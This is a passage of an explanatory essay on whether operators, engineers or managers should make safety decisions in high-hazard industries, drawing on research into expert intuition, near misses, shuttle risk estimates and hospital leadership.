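# Operational experience and managerial expertise in safety decisions at high-hazard organisations

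## What is the disagreement about who should make safety decisions?

High-hazard organisations, such as nuclear plants, airlines, oil rigs and chemical works, are those whose normal work could cause a disaster if the people running it lost control. Most go a long time between serious accidents, which makes learning difficult. In *Organizational Learning Activities in High-hazard Industries*, Carroll (1998) looked at nuclear and chemical plants and observed that such companies cannot rely on trial and error alone, so they must learn from precursors and near misses (events that could have become accidents but did not). Someone still has to decide, often with little evidence, whether to stop a process that may be going wrong, whether to restart it, and how much to spend on making it safer.

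Some people think safety decisions at high-hazard organisations should belong to those who run the technology, or who ran it earlier in their careers. Others would give them to managers, who are skilled in running organisations and have to answer for the whole of one. Engineers do not fit neatly into either group, since they may know how a machine fails without ever having operated it.

The question has recently come up for companies that build advanced AI too. In 2026 The Straits Times reported on an essay by David Robinson, who had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years (*Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*). Robinson wants AI laboratories to have layers of redundant safeguards, as aviation and nuclear power do. Anyone who wants to copy those industries needs to know who makes their safety decisions and what those people know.

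### Operational, engineering and managerial knowledge

Operational experience is the knowledge people gain by running the technology or directly supervising those who run it. Engineering expertise is knowledge of how the technology works and how it can fail, with or without having operated it. Managerial expertise is skill in directing people, money and priorities across an organisation, whatever its technology. With a cooling pump, for example, the operator knows that it always runs rough after a cold night and that it sounds different this week. The engineer knows how much vibration the bearing can stand. The manager knows that the only crew able to replace it is busy at another site until March, and what it would take to get them back sooner.

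These kinds of knowledge tend to come with different outlooks. In *Three Cultures of Management*, Edgar Schein described operators, engineers and executives as groups that do not understand each other very well and often work at cross-purposes. Operators learn that the world is never quite as the rules describe it and that they depend on one another when something unexpected happens. Engineers prefer solutions that work without people, and trust technical routines more than teams. Executives worry about the organisation's financial survival because boards and investors make them. Engineers and executives also get their idea of good practice from peers in other companies, while operators form theirs locally. Schein therefore doubted that converting one executive to the operators' way of thinking would achieve much, because a successor would probably push the organisation back to where it was.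 He drew on case studies and other people's research, mainly to explain why companies fail to learn, and did not test whether any of the three groups makes safer decisions.

One person can hold all three kinds of knowledge. A plant director may have trained as an engineer, worked shifts in a control room and then spent fifteen years managing budgets. But what the director notices and worries about depends a good deal on their current job. According to Schein, as managers rise, they supervise other managers instead of operators, and find it harder and harder to get reliable information about the work itself.

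Schein gives a similar example from an airliner that crashed a few miles short of the runway. The captain kept circling while he tried to fix a landing-gear problem, although the flight engineer had been shouting for several minutes that they were running out of fuel. When researchers ran the situation in a simulator, captains again failed to hear the warning unless it came from a pilot of equal or higher rank. Everyone in the cockpit had operational experience, but the captain was commanding the aircraft as well as flying it, and being in command got in the way of his listening.

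Shift supervisors face a milder version of this conflict every day. In *Operational Decision-making in High-hazard Organizations*, Hayes studied them at a chemical plant, a nuclear power station and an air-navigation service because they link senior management to the minute-by-minute running of the system. In one part of the book, she treats them "both as employees and as professionals". As employees they are responsible for the company's output, but as professionals they also have standards that the company did not set. Many conflicts that appear to be between operators and managers are therefore conflicts between roles, and sometimes one person holds both. Promoting a former operator gives senior management someone with operational knowledge, but that person still faces the pressures of the post.

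### Decisions in minutes, at a set date, and over years

The argument also depends on the type of decision. Some decisions must be made in seconds or minutes, such as whether to shut down a reactor, abandon a landing or evacuate a deck. In a go/no-go decision, an organisation must decide at a fixed point whether to launch, restart or release. Decisions about budgets, staffing, maintenance and design take months or years, and few people at the time would describe them as safety decisions.

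Researchers classify safety decisions in slightly different ways. *Classification of risk to support decision-making in hazardous processes* separates strategic, operational, instantaneous and emergency decisions, partly because risk assessments made for designing a plant had proved to be weak guides for running it. *Decisions and decision support for major accident prevention in the process industries* draws on interviews and observation at a single large plant handling hazardous fluids and gas. Strategic decisions there resembled rational choice, where people compare the options and take the best one. Operational decisions fitted bounded rationality, where people with limited time and information settle for an option that is good enough. Instantaneous decisions fitted naturalistic decision-making, where people use experience to read a situation and often act without consciously weighing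 alternatives. Evidence from one plant is limited, but the pattern is plausible and suggests that the best person to make one type of decision may be a poor choice for another.

Experience on the job has its clearest advantage when a decision must be made within minutes, because managers elsewhere could not learn the facts in time. But few operators would claim they could set budgets and staffing for ten sites from a control room. The dispute is most open over go/no-go decisions. The date is usually known well ahead, so operators, engineers and managers can all take part. By then, however, the organisation has spent money and made promises, and everyone can see the consequences of a delay.

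Slow decisions, such as what to write in a procedure, also shape the fast ones that staff make during operations. In *Use of safety barriers in operational safety decision making*, Hayes accepts that fixed operating limits often spare staff from having to weigh production against safety in the moment. An oil refinery executive she describes at the start of her book went further. He saw nothing to study in the safety decisions of operational staff, because he thought the procedures already covered everything. If he were right, the people who wrote the procedures would have made the decisions in advance, and the supervisor would only carry them out. Hayes does not think that compliance with limits is the whole job, and her supervisors also face situations that the rule-writers did not foresee.

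### Authority, advice and accountability

"Making" a decision can mean having authority over it, a duty to advise on it, or accountability for it. A person has authority if their word is enough for the decision to take effect. A person with a duty to advise must tell the decision-maker what they know, including unwelcome information, but the decision-maker may overrule the advice. A person who is accountable must answer for the outcome afterwards to a board, a regulator or a court.

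Organisations often give the authority to make a safety decision and the accountability for its outcome to different people. A supervisor may have authority to stop a unit, while the site director answers for the accident if the supervisor does not stop it. Schein noted that accountability flows to the top of an organisation, where executives have great trouble finding out what is happening at the bottom. He thought this was why they build elaborate systems of information and control. Executives can reasonably complain that others want to make the decision and leave them the blame. Operators can complain just as reasonably when managers make the decision and investigators later focus on the operator who turned the valve.

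One question is whether safety departments should only advise managers or share their authority. *The Safety Leadership Paradox* (Cowley and Denyer, 2016) describes the position of the "system safety" school, whose best-known member is the engineer Nancy Leveson. That school leaves responsibility for safety with the managers and engineers who run projects and operations, but adds a powerful, independent safety function to challenge them. This function shares authority if managers need its agreement to proceed, and otherwise only advises them. Even giving advice is hard for safety staff. In *Beyond Safety Training* (2018), edited by Bieder, Gilbert and colleagues, the mining expert Jonathan Molyneux discusses safety staff who want to act as coaches but also have to check compliance, so workers on the shop floor sometimes regard them as police.

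### The case for operators and the case for managers

Operators are closest to the actual state of the plant, which may differ from what drawings and reports imply. Schein cites research by John Carroll and Constance Perin at nuclear plants, where operators understood very well how the systems depended on one another, but management one or two levels above the plant saw only separate technical and financial issues. If that is typical, a warning loses part of its meaning each time someone passes it upwards. For example, a worry about three faults in combination may become a list of three minor faults, each with a repair cost. Rules do not fully make up for this loss, because dangerous situations are often ones that no rule-writer imagined. Researchers who study high-reliability organisations, which they judge to have far fewer serious failures than their hazards would suggest, have therefore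 tended to favour making decisions low in the hierarchy.

However, operators' closeness to the plant has limits. In a modern chemical plant, they sit in a control room and infer the plant's condition from a screen instead of walking about, touching and smelling things. An operator who knows one unit intimately may also not know how an improvised fix will affect the next one. Cowley and Denyer report that the main objection of Leveson and her colleagues is that front-line staff may lack knowledge of the full system, so their improvisations can have unintended consequences. On this view, safety comes mostly from strategic engineering decisions and only occasionally from operators' freedom to do what seems sensible.

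Managers can also argue that safety takes money, which someone has to secure and allocate. Oedewald and Reiman (2007), in *Special characteristics of safety critical organizations*, point out that a company in serious financial difficulty will have trouble investing in safety and may even consider ignoring some of the rules. Someone has to keep the company solvent so that it can keep paying for inspectors, spare parts and training. Someone also has to compare risks at different sites, because no single crew sees them all. Suppose that a new relief valve at one plant would cost as much as a second night-shift operator at another. Each crew can describe its own danger, but neither can say where the money would prevent more deaths. A manager with figures from both plants can at least try to estimate that.

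Still, the system-safety objection supports managers less than it may seem to, because it is based on the need for knowledge of the whole system, which is engineering expertise more than managerial expertise. Leveson and her colleagues also hold that decision-makers without a clear picture of how their decisions affect safety will sometimes get them wrong, and they cite both space shuttle disasters. By that standard, an executive who understands finance but not the plant is at least as poorly qualified as an operator who knows only one unit. The sociologist Charles Perrow goes further and thinks it almost impossible for any one person to understand all of such a system. If he is right, the choice is between people who each understand only part of it.

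Pascal Ughetto, in his chapter of the volume by Bieder and colleagues, takes a middle position within management. He contrasts central managers, whom companies recognise as the specialists in safety policy, with middle managers, who know the situations their teams actually meet but get little credit for it. He would give middle managers a larger part in setting their teams' rules. Schein rejected the idea of choosing one group over the others. He argued that each group is doing what it is supposed to do, and that the task is to get them to understand one another well enough to find solutions that all will carry out. That is sensible advice for a budget round, but it is less help to a supervisor with ten minutes to decide, because people who understand one another perfectly may still disagree, and someone then has to make the final decision.

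### An invented example: the ambiguous pressure reading

Suppose a shift supervisor at a chemical plant sees a pressure reading that is too high. The gauge may be faulty, or the vessel may be close to bursting. Say shutting down would cost $1 million in lost production, and an explosion would cost $1 billion, counting deaths, damage and all other losses.

Write *p* for the chance of an explosion if the plant keeps running. The expected cost of carrying on is *p* × $1 billion, and the cost of shutting down is $1 million. Shutting down pays when

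*p* × $1,000,000,000 > $1,000,000, or *p* > 0.001.

The threshold is therefore 0.1%, assuming that a shutdown is itself safe and certain to prevent the explosion. If it worked only 80% of the time, the threshold would rise to 0.125%, which hardly changes the problem.

Everyone at the plant might accept this rule and still disagree about what to do, because they disagree about *p*. *Framework for risk assessment*, from the Norwegian Geotechnical Institute (NGI), repeats a passage in which the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a space shuttle and its crew. They ranged from roughly 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among management. In the plant example, a probability of 1 in 100 makes the expected cost of carrying on $10 million, ten times the cost of a shutdown. At 1 in 100,000 it is $10,000, a hundredth of the cost of a shutdown. Operational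 experience helps in estimating *p*, since the supervisor may know how often this gauge has misread before, and so does engineering expertise about what the vessel can bear.

Knowing the plant does not help someone decide how much to value a life. Suppose the $1 billion consists of $800 million in damage and twenty deaths valued at $10 million each. Someone who thinks $60 million per death is more accurate gets a total of $2 billion, which lowers the threshold from 0.1% to 0.05%. At a probability of 0.07%, that person would shut down and a colleague using the lower value would not, although they agree on every fact about the pressure.

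The best decision also depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose an explosion would cause $1 billion in losses, of which the company would bear only $200 million, with insurers, neighbours and the workers' families bearing the rest. The company would bear the whole $1 million cost of a shutdown. Counting only its own losses, it should keep running until the chance of an explosion passes 0.5%, but counting everyone's losses, it should shut down once the chance passes 0.1%. The supervisor's incentives are different again, because he or she pays none of the $1 million and may be standing 200 metres from the vessel.

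Senior managers could settle some of this beforehand by setting a pressure at which the supervisor must shut down, so that nobody has to weigh lives against money at three in the morning. The supervisor would then only have to judge whether the pressure had reached that limit, but this would still be difficult if the gauge might be wrong.

How the company treats the supervisor after a shutdown matters as much as the supervisor's formal authority to order one. Suppose the chance of an explosion is 1%, ten times the threshold, so shutting down is clearly right. Over a hundred such cases, the company would spend $100 million on shutdowns and avoid, on average, one explosion costing $1 billion. But in about ninety-nine of them the vessel would have held, and the supervisor would have to explain to a manager why the plant had lost $1 million over a bad gauge.

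## What does hands-on experience teach about danger, and what can it not teach?

The supervisor with the doubtful gauge has to estimate the chance of an explosion. Years of experience at the plant help much more with some parts of that estimate than with others.

### How experienced people size up a situation

In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues studied how fire crew commanders choose what to do at a burning building, where nobody has time to list and compare options. The commanders usually thought of only one option, though the researchers had guessed they would narrow the choice to two.

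Klein later reviewed these findings with Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuition went wrong. Their paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), describes how the commanders decide. A commander recognises the fire as a familiar kind, which brings a plausible course of action to mind. The commander then imagines carrying it out in this building. If it would work, the crew does it, and the commander considers no other options. If it has a flaw, the commander changes it, or moves to the next most plausible action if the flaw is hard to fix.

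Fire commanders decide by recognising patterns, which Klein called recognition-primed decision-making. The patterns come from more than a decade of fires, including some the commanders had only imagined or discussed, and help them judge how flames will spread or whether a house is about to collapse. Researchers have since found that military commanders and managers of offshore oil installations decide the same way.

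People who have this kind of knowledge often cannot explain it. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first say how they knew, but when interviewers took them through particular cases, a set of signs emerged. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Researchers later confirmed the signs with nurses at another hospital and turned them into a course for newcomers. A manager who tells a worried operator to come back with evidence may therefore be sending away someone who is right. But the course suggests that careful questioning can help people pass on part of what experience has taught them.

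Klein's studies describe how respected practitioners decide, but they do not necessarily show that those practitioners decide well. Researchers in his tradition mostly identify experts by asking their colleagues and looking for a history of good outcomes. This is reasonable in firefighting, because crews can compare how far fires spread under different captains. But almost everyone at a nuclear plant has a history of good outcomes, so that history does little to identify the experts there.

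### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition but mostly agreed. Both would trust it where the environment is regular enough to offer reliable cues and the person has had long practice with quick, unmistakable feedback. A burning building usually gives some sign before it falls, and a commander who misreads the sign soon finds out. Long-term political forecasting does not meet these conditions, and the experts whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock followed for years did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions is real but develops only under identifiable conditions.

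Kahneman and Klein point out that people cannot tell a sound intuition from a baseless one by how sure they feel. The two researchers would judge an intuition by the person's history of practice instead.

By that standard, an operator can be an expert at one task and a beginner at another on the same shift. Someone who has started up a unit three hundred times has had plenty of practice and prompt feedback, and will probably notice when the next start-up goes oddly, but has had no practice with the vessel bursting. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven pattern "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm in most professions. Weather forecasters, for instance, predict temperature better than hail. Firefighters who know ordinary fires well may never have had the chance to learn how a skyscraper behaves when the heat shielding on its frame is damaged. Managers who learned their trade at coal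 and oil plants face a similar difficulty when they move to nuclear ones.

Of the two psychologists, Klein stresses that real experts can tell when a situation is new to them, and that engineers and forecasters tend to refuse questions outside their field. Kahneman worries about professionals who master one task and then bring the same confidence to another they have not mastered. Klein's point is encouraging for safety, because operators only need to know thoroughly what is normal to notice something abnormal, and they learn that from their daily work. But judging how dangerous the abnormality is takes other knowledge, so Kahneman's worry fully applies to that judgement.

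Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the case of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, but he did not wash his hands in between, so he spread the disease and made his hunches come true. An operator who silences a nuisance alarm every night for a year with no ill effect is getting similarly misleading feedback.

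### Setting a limit in advance

For a study subtitled *Drawing a Line in the Sand*, Jan Hayes collected and examined stories that operational managers told about their own decisions. She chose these managers partly because earlier researchers had concentrated on control-room and field staff, or on the strategic decisions of senior managers, and had passed over the people in between. The managers used rules as a guide but also drew on long experience. In an awkward situation, they could use that experience to set a limit for that situation alone, beyond which work would stop. This let them apply their experience before the pressure of the moment could distort their judgement.

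Suppose a pump seal starts to leak at noon, within what the procedures allow, and the fitters expect to mend it by six. The supervisor might decide at noon to shut the unit down if the leak doubles, or if the seal is still leaking at six. At six the fitters will probably want another half an hour, which will seem like a small delay. Setting the limit at noon lets the supervisor settle the question before anyone is tired and before the repair is nearly finished, instead of having to argue against each extension separately. The supervisor can also base the limit on the state of the plant that day, which senior managers can't do when they write limits into procedures years ahead.

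The evidence that this works is thin. Hayes presents all three of her cases as high-reliability organisations, so she has no plant with a bad record to compare them with, and supervisors at such a plant may have drawn lines too. The managers were also describing their own decisions, and may have left out the lines they quietly moved. It is also hard to know where to put the line. An experienced supervisor knows how fast leaks of this sort usually grow, but not necessarily how near the pump is to breaking up, if nobody on the site has ever seen one break up.

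### Why a whole career can pass without a disaster

Take a plant where the chance of a disaster is 1 in 1,000 each year. The chance of working there for thirty years without one is

0.999³⁰ ≈ 0.97,

so about 97% of thirty-year careers contain no disaster. At a plant ten times as dangerous, with a yearly chance of 1 in 100, the figure is still 74%.

A career without a disaster is therefore weak evidence that a plant is safe. A manager might start out thinking that the yearly risk of disaster is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. After thirty years without one, the manager should put the probability of the lower risk at only 57%. If the two possibilities were 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, the probability of the lower risk would rise from 50% to only 51%.

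Asking more veterans from the same plant does not help much. Twenty people who worked there over the same thirty years have seen thirty plant-years between them, not six hundred. They may all agree that the plant is safe, and they may well be right, but they are all relying on the same thirty years without a serious accident.

Operators learn a great deal about the smaller failures that combine to cause a disaster. Suppose a disaster happens only in a year when three separate things go wrong, each with a yearly chance of 1 in 10. If they are independent, the chance of all three is 1 in 1,000. Over thirty years, an operator would see each failure about three times and learn how it starts and how crews deal with it, but would most likely never see all three in the same year. Estimating the risk of disaster therefore requires multiplying the chances and knowing whether the failures are independent.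 If one of the three always causes another, the risk is 1 in 100. The research on nuclear plants that Schein cited suggests that operators may know about such links before any analyst does.

### Learning from near misses

Near misses are more common than disasters, so they offer more chances to learn about danger, but Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, of Georgetown University, doubted that people use them well. In their first study, reported in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), they asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. The manager's decisions led to a successful mission in one version, a failure in another, and a near miss in a third, where only chance prevented failure. Participants rated the manager who had the near miss about as well as the successful one, and gave the one who failed significantly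 different ratings.

Dillon and Tinsley then had participants make decisions themselves instead of judging other people's. In one experiment, they gave everyone the same data on past failures, but gave only some participants information about a near miss. Those participants tended to choose the riskier option, because the danger felt smaller to them.

In Dillon and Tinsley's analysis, people felt safer after a hazard passed without harm, but they did not necessarily lower the probability they gave for a failure. Feeling safer could be sensible, because each harmless outcome is a little more reason to think the hazard was never so dangerous, but the analysis suggests that this is not the main explanation. If operators behave the same way, a manager who checks their risk estimates every year could find the numbers unchanged while the crew has started to take more chances.

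General knowledge of risk does not seem to prevent this. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) reported that experts in risk analysis and natural disasters, like members of the public, chose less insurance after a near miss, and sometimes none. Both groups were less willing to evacuate before a hurricane if they had previously escaped one by chance.

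Near misses can lead to action as well as complacency, however. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examines when each occurs, with examples that include an oil rig in the path of a storm. People underestimate the danger when they see the event as a disaster that did not occur. A crew could describe a storm as one that missed the rig by ten miles, or describe the same storm as one that would have sunk it if the wind had changed an hour later. The researchers count only escapes that depended on chance as near misses, and exclude last-minute rescues. In practice a crew may find the two hard to separate, and may prefer to remember a lucky escape as the result of skill.

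Choices about imagined missions and hurricanes are limited evidence about people who work beside the hazard. Someone who was standing near a vessel when the relief valve lifted may remember it better than someone who read a paragraph about it. Kahneman and Klein thought that the experts Klein studied were less prone to overconfidence, perhaps because their mistakes put them in personal danger. The evidence from the NASA participants is also limited, because they were asked to rate a manager, not to take a risk themselves.

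### Were the shuttle engineers right?

People at NASA gave very different estimates of the chance of losing a space shuttle on a flight, and analysts could later check them against thirty years of flights. Working engineers put the chance at 1 in 100, and management put it at 1 in 100,000. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman's appendix to the presidential commission's report on the loss of the Challenger, points out that at management's rate NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Accounts of the official figure vary. *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Bryan O'Connor, a later director of shuttle operations at NASA, gave the estimate before Challenger as 1 in 10,000, which is still far lower than the engineers' estimate.

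NASA's safety office in Houston later estimated what the risk had been at each stage of the programme. A news report on collectSPACE, a website for space enthusiasts, put it at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next sixteen, ending with the loss of Challenger. By those figures, management had underestimated the risk by a factor of about 10,000 and the engineers by a factor of about ten.

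The flight record alone cannot show whether the engineers underestimated the risk by that much. One shuttle was lost in the first twenty-five flights. If the risk was 1 in 100 on each flight, the chance of exactly one loss was about 20%. With the later estimates of 1 in 9 and then 1 in 10, it was about 19%. With management's estimate of 1 in 100,000, it was 0.025%. The record is therefore strong evidence against management's estimate, but it fits the engineers' estimate and the later ones almost equally well. If the later figures are right, NASA was lucky to complete the first twenty-four flights without a loss, since the chance of doing so was only about 7%.

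The later figures also come from a model. *Shuttle Risk Progression* describes how NASA took its most recent risk model of the shuttle, added lessons from three decades of flying, and calculated backwards to the early flights. The results therefore depend on knowledge that nobody had in 1981. Over the whole programme, which lost two shuttles in 135 flights, the engineers' figure looks fairly accurate. For the early flights, it was probably wrong too, though by less than management's.

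Feynman's comparison is also between engineers and managers. The engineers knew the hardware and how it might fail, but nobody had spent a career operating shuttles by 1986, so the episode is stronger evidence for the value of engineering expertise than for the value of operational experience.

### What managers and risk analysts can add

Pooling records from many sites is the obvious remedy for the limited experience at any one site. If a plant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster each year, it takes about 3,000 plant-years to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. No single crew will ever accumulate that much experience, but an industry with 400 plants will in seven and a half years, and a head office or a regulator can keep the combined records.

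Feynman reported that the range safety officer had gone through nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. That crude count, from many different rockets, came closer to the later estimates for the early shuttle flights than the engineers' figure did. Cross and Vesely, in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, have since proposed a way to estimate the risk of new launch vehicles from such records. They argue that new vehicles fail on early flights much more often than formal risk analysis predicts, because analysts usually model a mature vehicle, after testing and flying have exposed its early faults.

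Senior managers are well placed to collect figures from many sites, but they may not learn from them, and they have reasons to prefer some answers to others. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) traced part of the trouble to NASA's resistance to probabilistic risk analysis, and quoted Will Willoughby, a former head of reliability there, as saying "Statistics don't count for anything".

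In many fields, mechanical rules do at least as well as experienced people. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared such rules with professionals' judgements. The rules did better in 63 studies, the professionals did better in 8, and there was no difference in 65. But Kahneman and Klein say that building a good rule requires a body of similar cases, a clear measure of the outcome, and conditions that are unlikely to change soon. Banks have all three for personal loans, but no one has all three for refinery explosions.

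An industry's average risk can hide its most dangerous plants. If 5% of plants have a yearly risk of 1 in 100 and the rest have 1 in 2,000, the average is close to 1 in 1,000, which understates the risk at the dangerous plants tenfold. The people who work at a plant are the most likely to know which kind it is. Risk at a single site can also rise. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013), a journal paper from the same NASA project, found that the shuttle's risk changed in steps instead of falling smoothly with practice, and that it could rise when NASA traded safety margin for performance. An analyst who works from past flights needs someone close to the vehicle to tell them that the margin has been lost.

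Outsiders are also supposed to be free of local habits, such as growing used to an alarm, but this seems to help only if they are already checking whether luck played a part. Dillon and Tinsley's NASA participants were rating somebody else's project and had no habits of their own to defend, yet they still treated a lucky escape as a success.

Leaders may be able to help staff recognise near misses. *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, from BYU News, described a study of in-flight anomalies on unmanned NASA missions from 1989 to 2010. The organisation was better at recognising near misses when its leaders stressed the importance of safety and of the projects. Leaders often talk more about safety after an accident, when staff are already nervous, so their emphasis may not fully explain the difference. Still, a manager can set that emphasis without having run the technology.

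Klein has also suggested the premortem, a way to draw out what experienced staff know about disasters they have never seen. A project team describes its plan, then imagines that the plan has ended in disaster, and everyone takes two minutes to write down why. A facilitator collects each person's reasons, starting with the leader's. Kahneman and Klein both like the method because people usually suppress their doubts as an organisation commits to a plan, and the exercise requires them to voice those doubts. The team gets a list of possible causes without probabilities, so it would still need failure records from elsewhere to decide which causes to spend money on.

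## Do organisations led by people who have done the work have better safety records?

If years on the job help people notice danger, organisations whose leaders have that experience ought to be safer. Hospitals are a natural place to test this, because doctors run some of them and career managers run others. A doctor who becomes chief executive is much like an operator who becomes plant director, since both have spent years doing the work they now oversee. Deaths are also frequent enough, even in good hospitals, to give researchers plenty of data.

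### Hospitals with doctors in charge

Goodall (2011), in *Physician-leaders and hospital performance*, looked up the chief executives of the 100 American hospitals ranked highest by US News & World Report in each of three specialties: cancer, digestive disorders and heart care. Doctors ran 51 of the cancer hospitals, 34 of those for digestive disorders and 37 of those for heart care. The ranking scores hospitals out of 100, and those run by doctors scored 8 to 9 points higher on average than the others. That difference is about two-thirds of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores are spread). Among the cancer hospitals, those run by doctors averaged 31.6 and the others averaged 23.6.

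Goodall explains such results with a theory of expert leadership. She argues that people who have worked in an organisation's core business have a deep, intuitive knowledge of it that helps them make decisions and set strategy. Doctors may also find a fellow doctor more credible as a leader, which could help the hospital recruit good staff. Goodall had asked the same question about universities and top researchers. She accepts that nobody properly understands how the effect would work.

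The scores only partly measure safety. A patient safety index counts for 5% of the total, and death rates within 30 days of admission, adjusted for how ill the patients were, make up roughly a third. Most of the rest depends on staffing, equipment and a survey of doctors about each hospital's reputation. If doctors think more highly of hospitals run by other doctors, the survey alone could produce some of the gap.

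It is also unclear whether the doctors made these hospitals good. Doctors ran only 235 of about 6,500 hospitals in the United States, or under 4%, but more than a third of those in each of Goodall's lists. Doctors may make better leaders, or famous hospitals may like to appoint eminent doctors, who in turn like to work at famous hospitals. Goodall raises the second explanation herself, and replies that the best hospitals have the widest choice of candidates, so it is interesting that they choose doctors. That is a fair point, but hospital boards may be choosing for prestige.

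A study of chemical plants would have the same problem. Suppose an industry has 50 well-run plants, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance of a disaster in any year, and 50 badly run ones, each with a 1 in 500 chance. The well-run plants keep their staff and promote from within, so former operators run 40 of them. Former operators run only 10 of the badly run plants. The average yearly risk is then 0.08% at plants run by former operators and 0.17% at the others. Former operators seem to halve the risk, although in this example a plant's risk doesn't depend on who runs it.

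Reverse causation could also make former operators look worse than they are. After a serious incident, a board may appoint a director who knows the plant well. Researchers would then find former operators in charge of the most troubled sites and might blame them for problems that began before they took over.

### When the chief executive changes

Researchers cannot randomly assign chief executives to hospitals, as Goodall has pointed out, but they can follow the same person from one hospital to another. Janke, Propper and Sadun (2019) did this in *The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector*, using records of 469 chief executives in England's National Health Service from 2000 to 2013. Ninety-five of them had run two hospitals for at least two years each. If some chief executives are consistently better than others, both of the hospitals they run should do better than expected.

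The researchers found that chief executives whose first hospital had beaten expectations on clinical results, including deaths after heart attacks, strokes and hip fractures, were no more likely than others to do well at their second. A standard statistical test did suggest that individual chief executives mattered, but it suggested the same when the researchers randomly assigned them to hospitals in a simulation. By contrast, chief executives who earned more than expected in one post tended to do so in the next.

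These results are weak evidence about doctors in particular, because only five of the 95 were doctors. The median chief executive also stayed in a post for only three years, which may be too short to change an organisation with several thousand staff.

Janke and colleagues then looked at whether chief executives with certain backgrounds did better in certain types of hospital. The link between a clinical background, usually in nursing, and good clinical results was 0.20 standard deviations stronger in teaching hospitals than in others. This does not clearly support expert leadership, because the figure for private-sector experience, which ranged from pharmaceuticals to retail and transport, was almost the same, at 0.21. Of the 80 comparisons of this kind that the researchers made, seven passed the usual test of significance, and about four would be expected to pass by luck.

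A reform in Chile allows a stronger test because public hospitals adopted it at different times. It introduced competitive recruitment and better pay for their chief executives. In *Managers and Public Hospital Performance*, Muñoz and Otero Ruiz-Tagle (2025) compared hospitals that had adopted the reform with those that had not. They found that it reduced mortality by 8%, and that a change in the mix of patients did not explain the fall. The reform replaced doctors who had no management training with people who had studied management. According to Columbia Business School, the researchers tied the improvement specifically to hospitals whose managers had a background in business and management.

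Fewer patients died after Chilean hospitals replaced leaders who had done the work, which poses a problem for the theory of expert leadership. However, some of the replacements were also doctors, with a qualification in management. The results are therefore evidence against relying on medical experience alone, but they do not show whether the best leader has both kinds of training. Better pay and open competition may also have attracted more capable candidates, whatever they had studied.

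Glenn (2026), in *Profit Pressures in Nonprofit Care*, studied how US hospitals reacted when the government began to tie their payments to quality in 2012. Hospitals could now lose money if too many patients were readmitted soon after going home. She compared 62 nonprofit hospitals that always had a doctor among their top executives with 389 that never did, giving more weight to those whose earlier trends were similar. Both groups reduced readmissions, but the hospitals without doctors among their top executives reduced them by about 0.3 percentage points more, from an average of around 21%. She found no clear difference in deaths. When she compared hospitals by their chief executive alone, the difference in readmissions favoured those led by doctors but was not statistically significant.

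Glenn's results suggest that doctors had given more weight to patients' welfare before anyone paid them to, and that other executives responded more to the money. Doctors also seemed to know more about how to improve care. The extra fall in readmissions may not all have been good for patients. Glenn cites earlier research that attributed around 40% of the fall under the main penalty scheme to hospitals being selective about patients. Managers who respond strongly to a financial target can do a lot of good if the target is the right one. For a refinery, it would be hard to find a yearly figure that captured the risk of an explosion.

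### Patient deaths, injuries at work and major accidents

Kaiser, Schmid and Schlüchtermann (2020) compared 370 German hospitals in 2016, adjusting for size, ownership, competition and the chief executive's tenure. Hospitals run by doctors had lower death rates from pneumonia and more satisfied patients. Those run by people with economics or business degrees had better results in hip and knee surgery, and somewhat better finances. The data cover a single year, so they are open to the same doubts about selection as Goodall's. Because the link between the chief executive's background and patient outcomes differed even between pneumonia and joint surgery, the pneumonia result is unlikely to be a good guide to explosions at a chemical plant.

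These studies measure what happens to hospital patients, who are already ill and are treated one at a time. None counts major accidents at plants, which can kill many healthy people at once. Other research is even less relevant. For example, Veronesi, Jacobsen and Altanlar (2025), in *Does (professional) leadership matter for staff satisfaction?*, followed hospital boards over time but measured staff satisfaction.

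Injuries at work and major accidents often have different causes, even though both happen on the same site and under the same managers. Suppose a plant has twenty injuries a year, mostly from falls, cuts and strained backs. A new director buys better ladders and gloves, and the number drops to ten. The director deserves credit for this, but the new equipment does nothing about a corroding pressure vessel. The plant may even have become more dangerous overall if the money for the ladders came out of the budget for inspecting vessels.

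Good leadership might still reduce all these kinds of harm, since a director who listens to staff will probably hear about broken ladders and corroded vessels from the same people. But before using patient deaths or injuries to judge who should run a refinery, researchers would need to show that organisations that do well on those measures also have fewer major accidents.

### How many plants would a study need?

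Researchers could instead count major accidents directly. Take 100 plants, with former operators in charge of 50 and career managers in charge of the other 50. If each plant has one accident per 1,000 years on average, then over ten years each group would expect

50 × 10 × 0.001 = 0.5 accidents.

Suppose instead that having a former operator in charge halves the risk, which would be a very large benefit. The expected number of accidents over the ten years would be 0.25 at the former operators' plants and still 0.5 at the managers' plants. There is a 47% chance that neither group has an accident, a 32% chance that the managers' plants have more, and a 14% chance that the former operators' plants have more, which would mislead researchers. In the remaining cases, the two groups have the same number of accidents, with at least one each.

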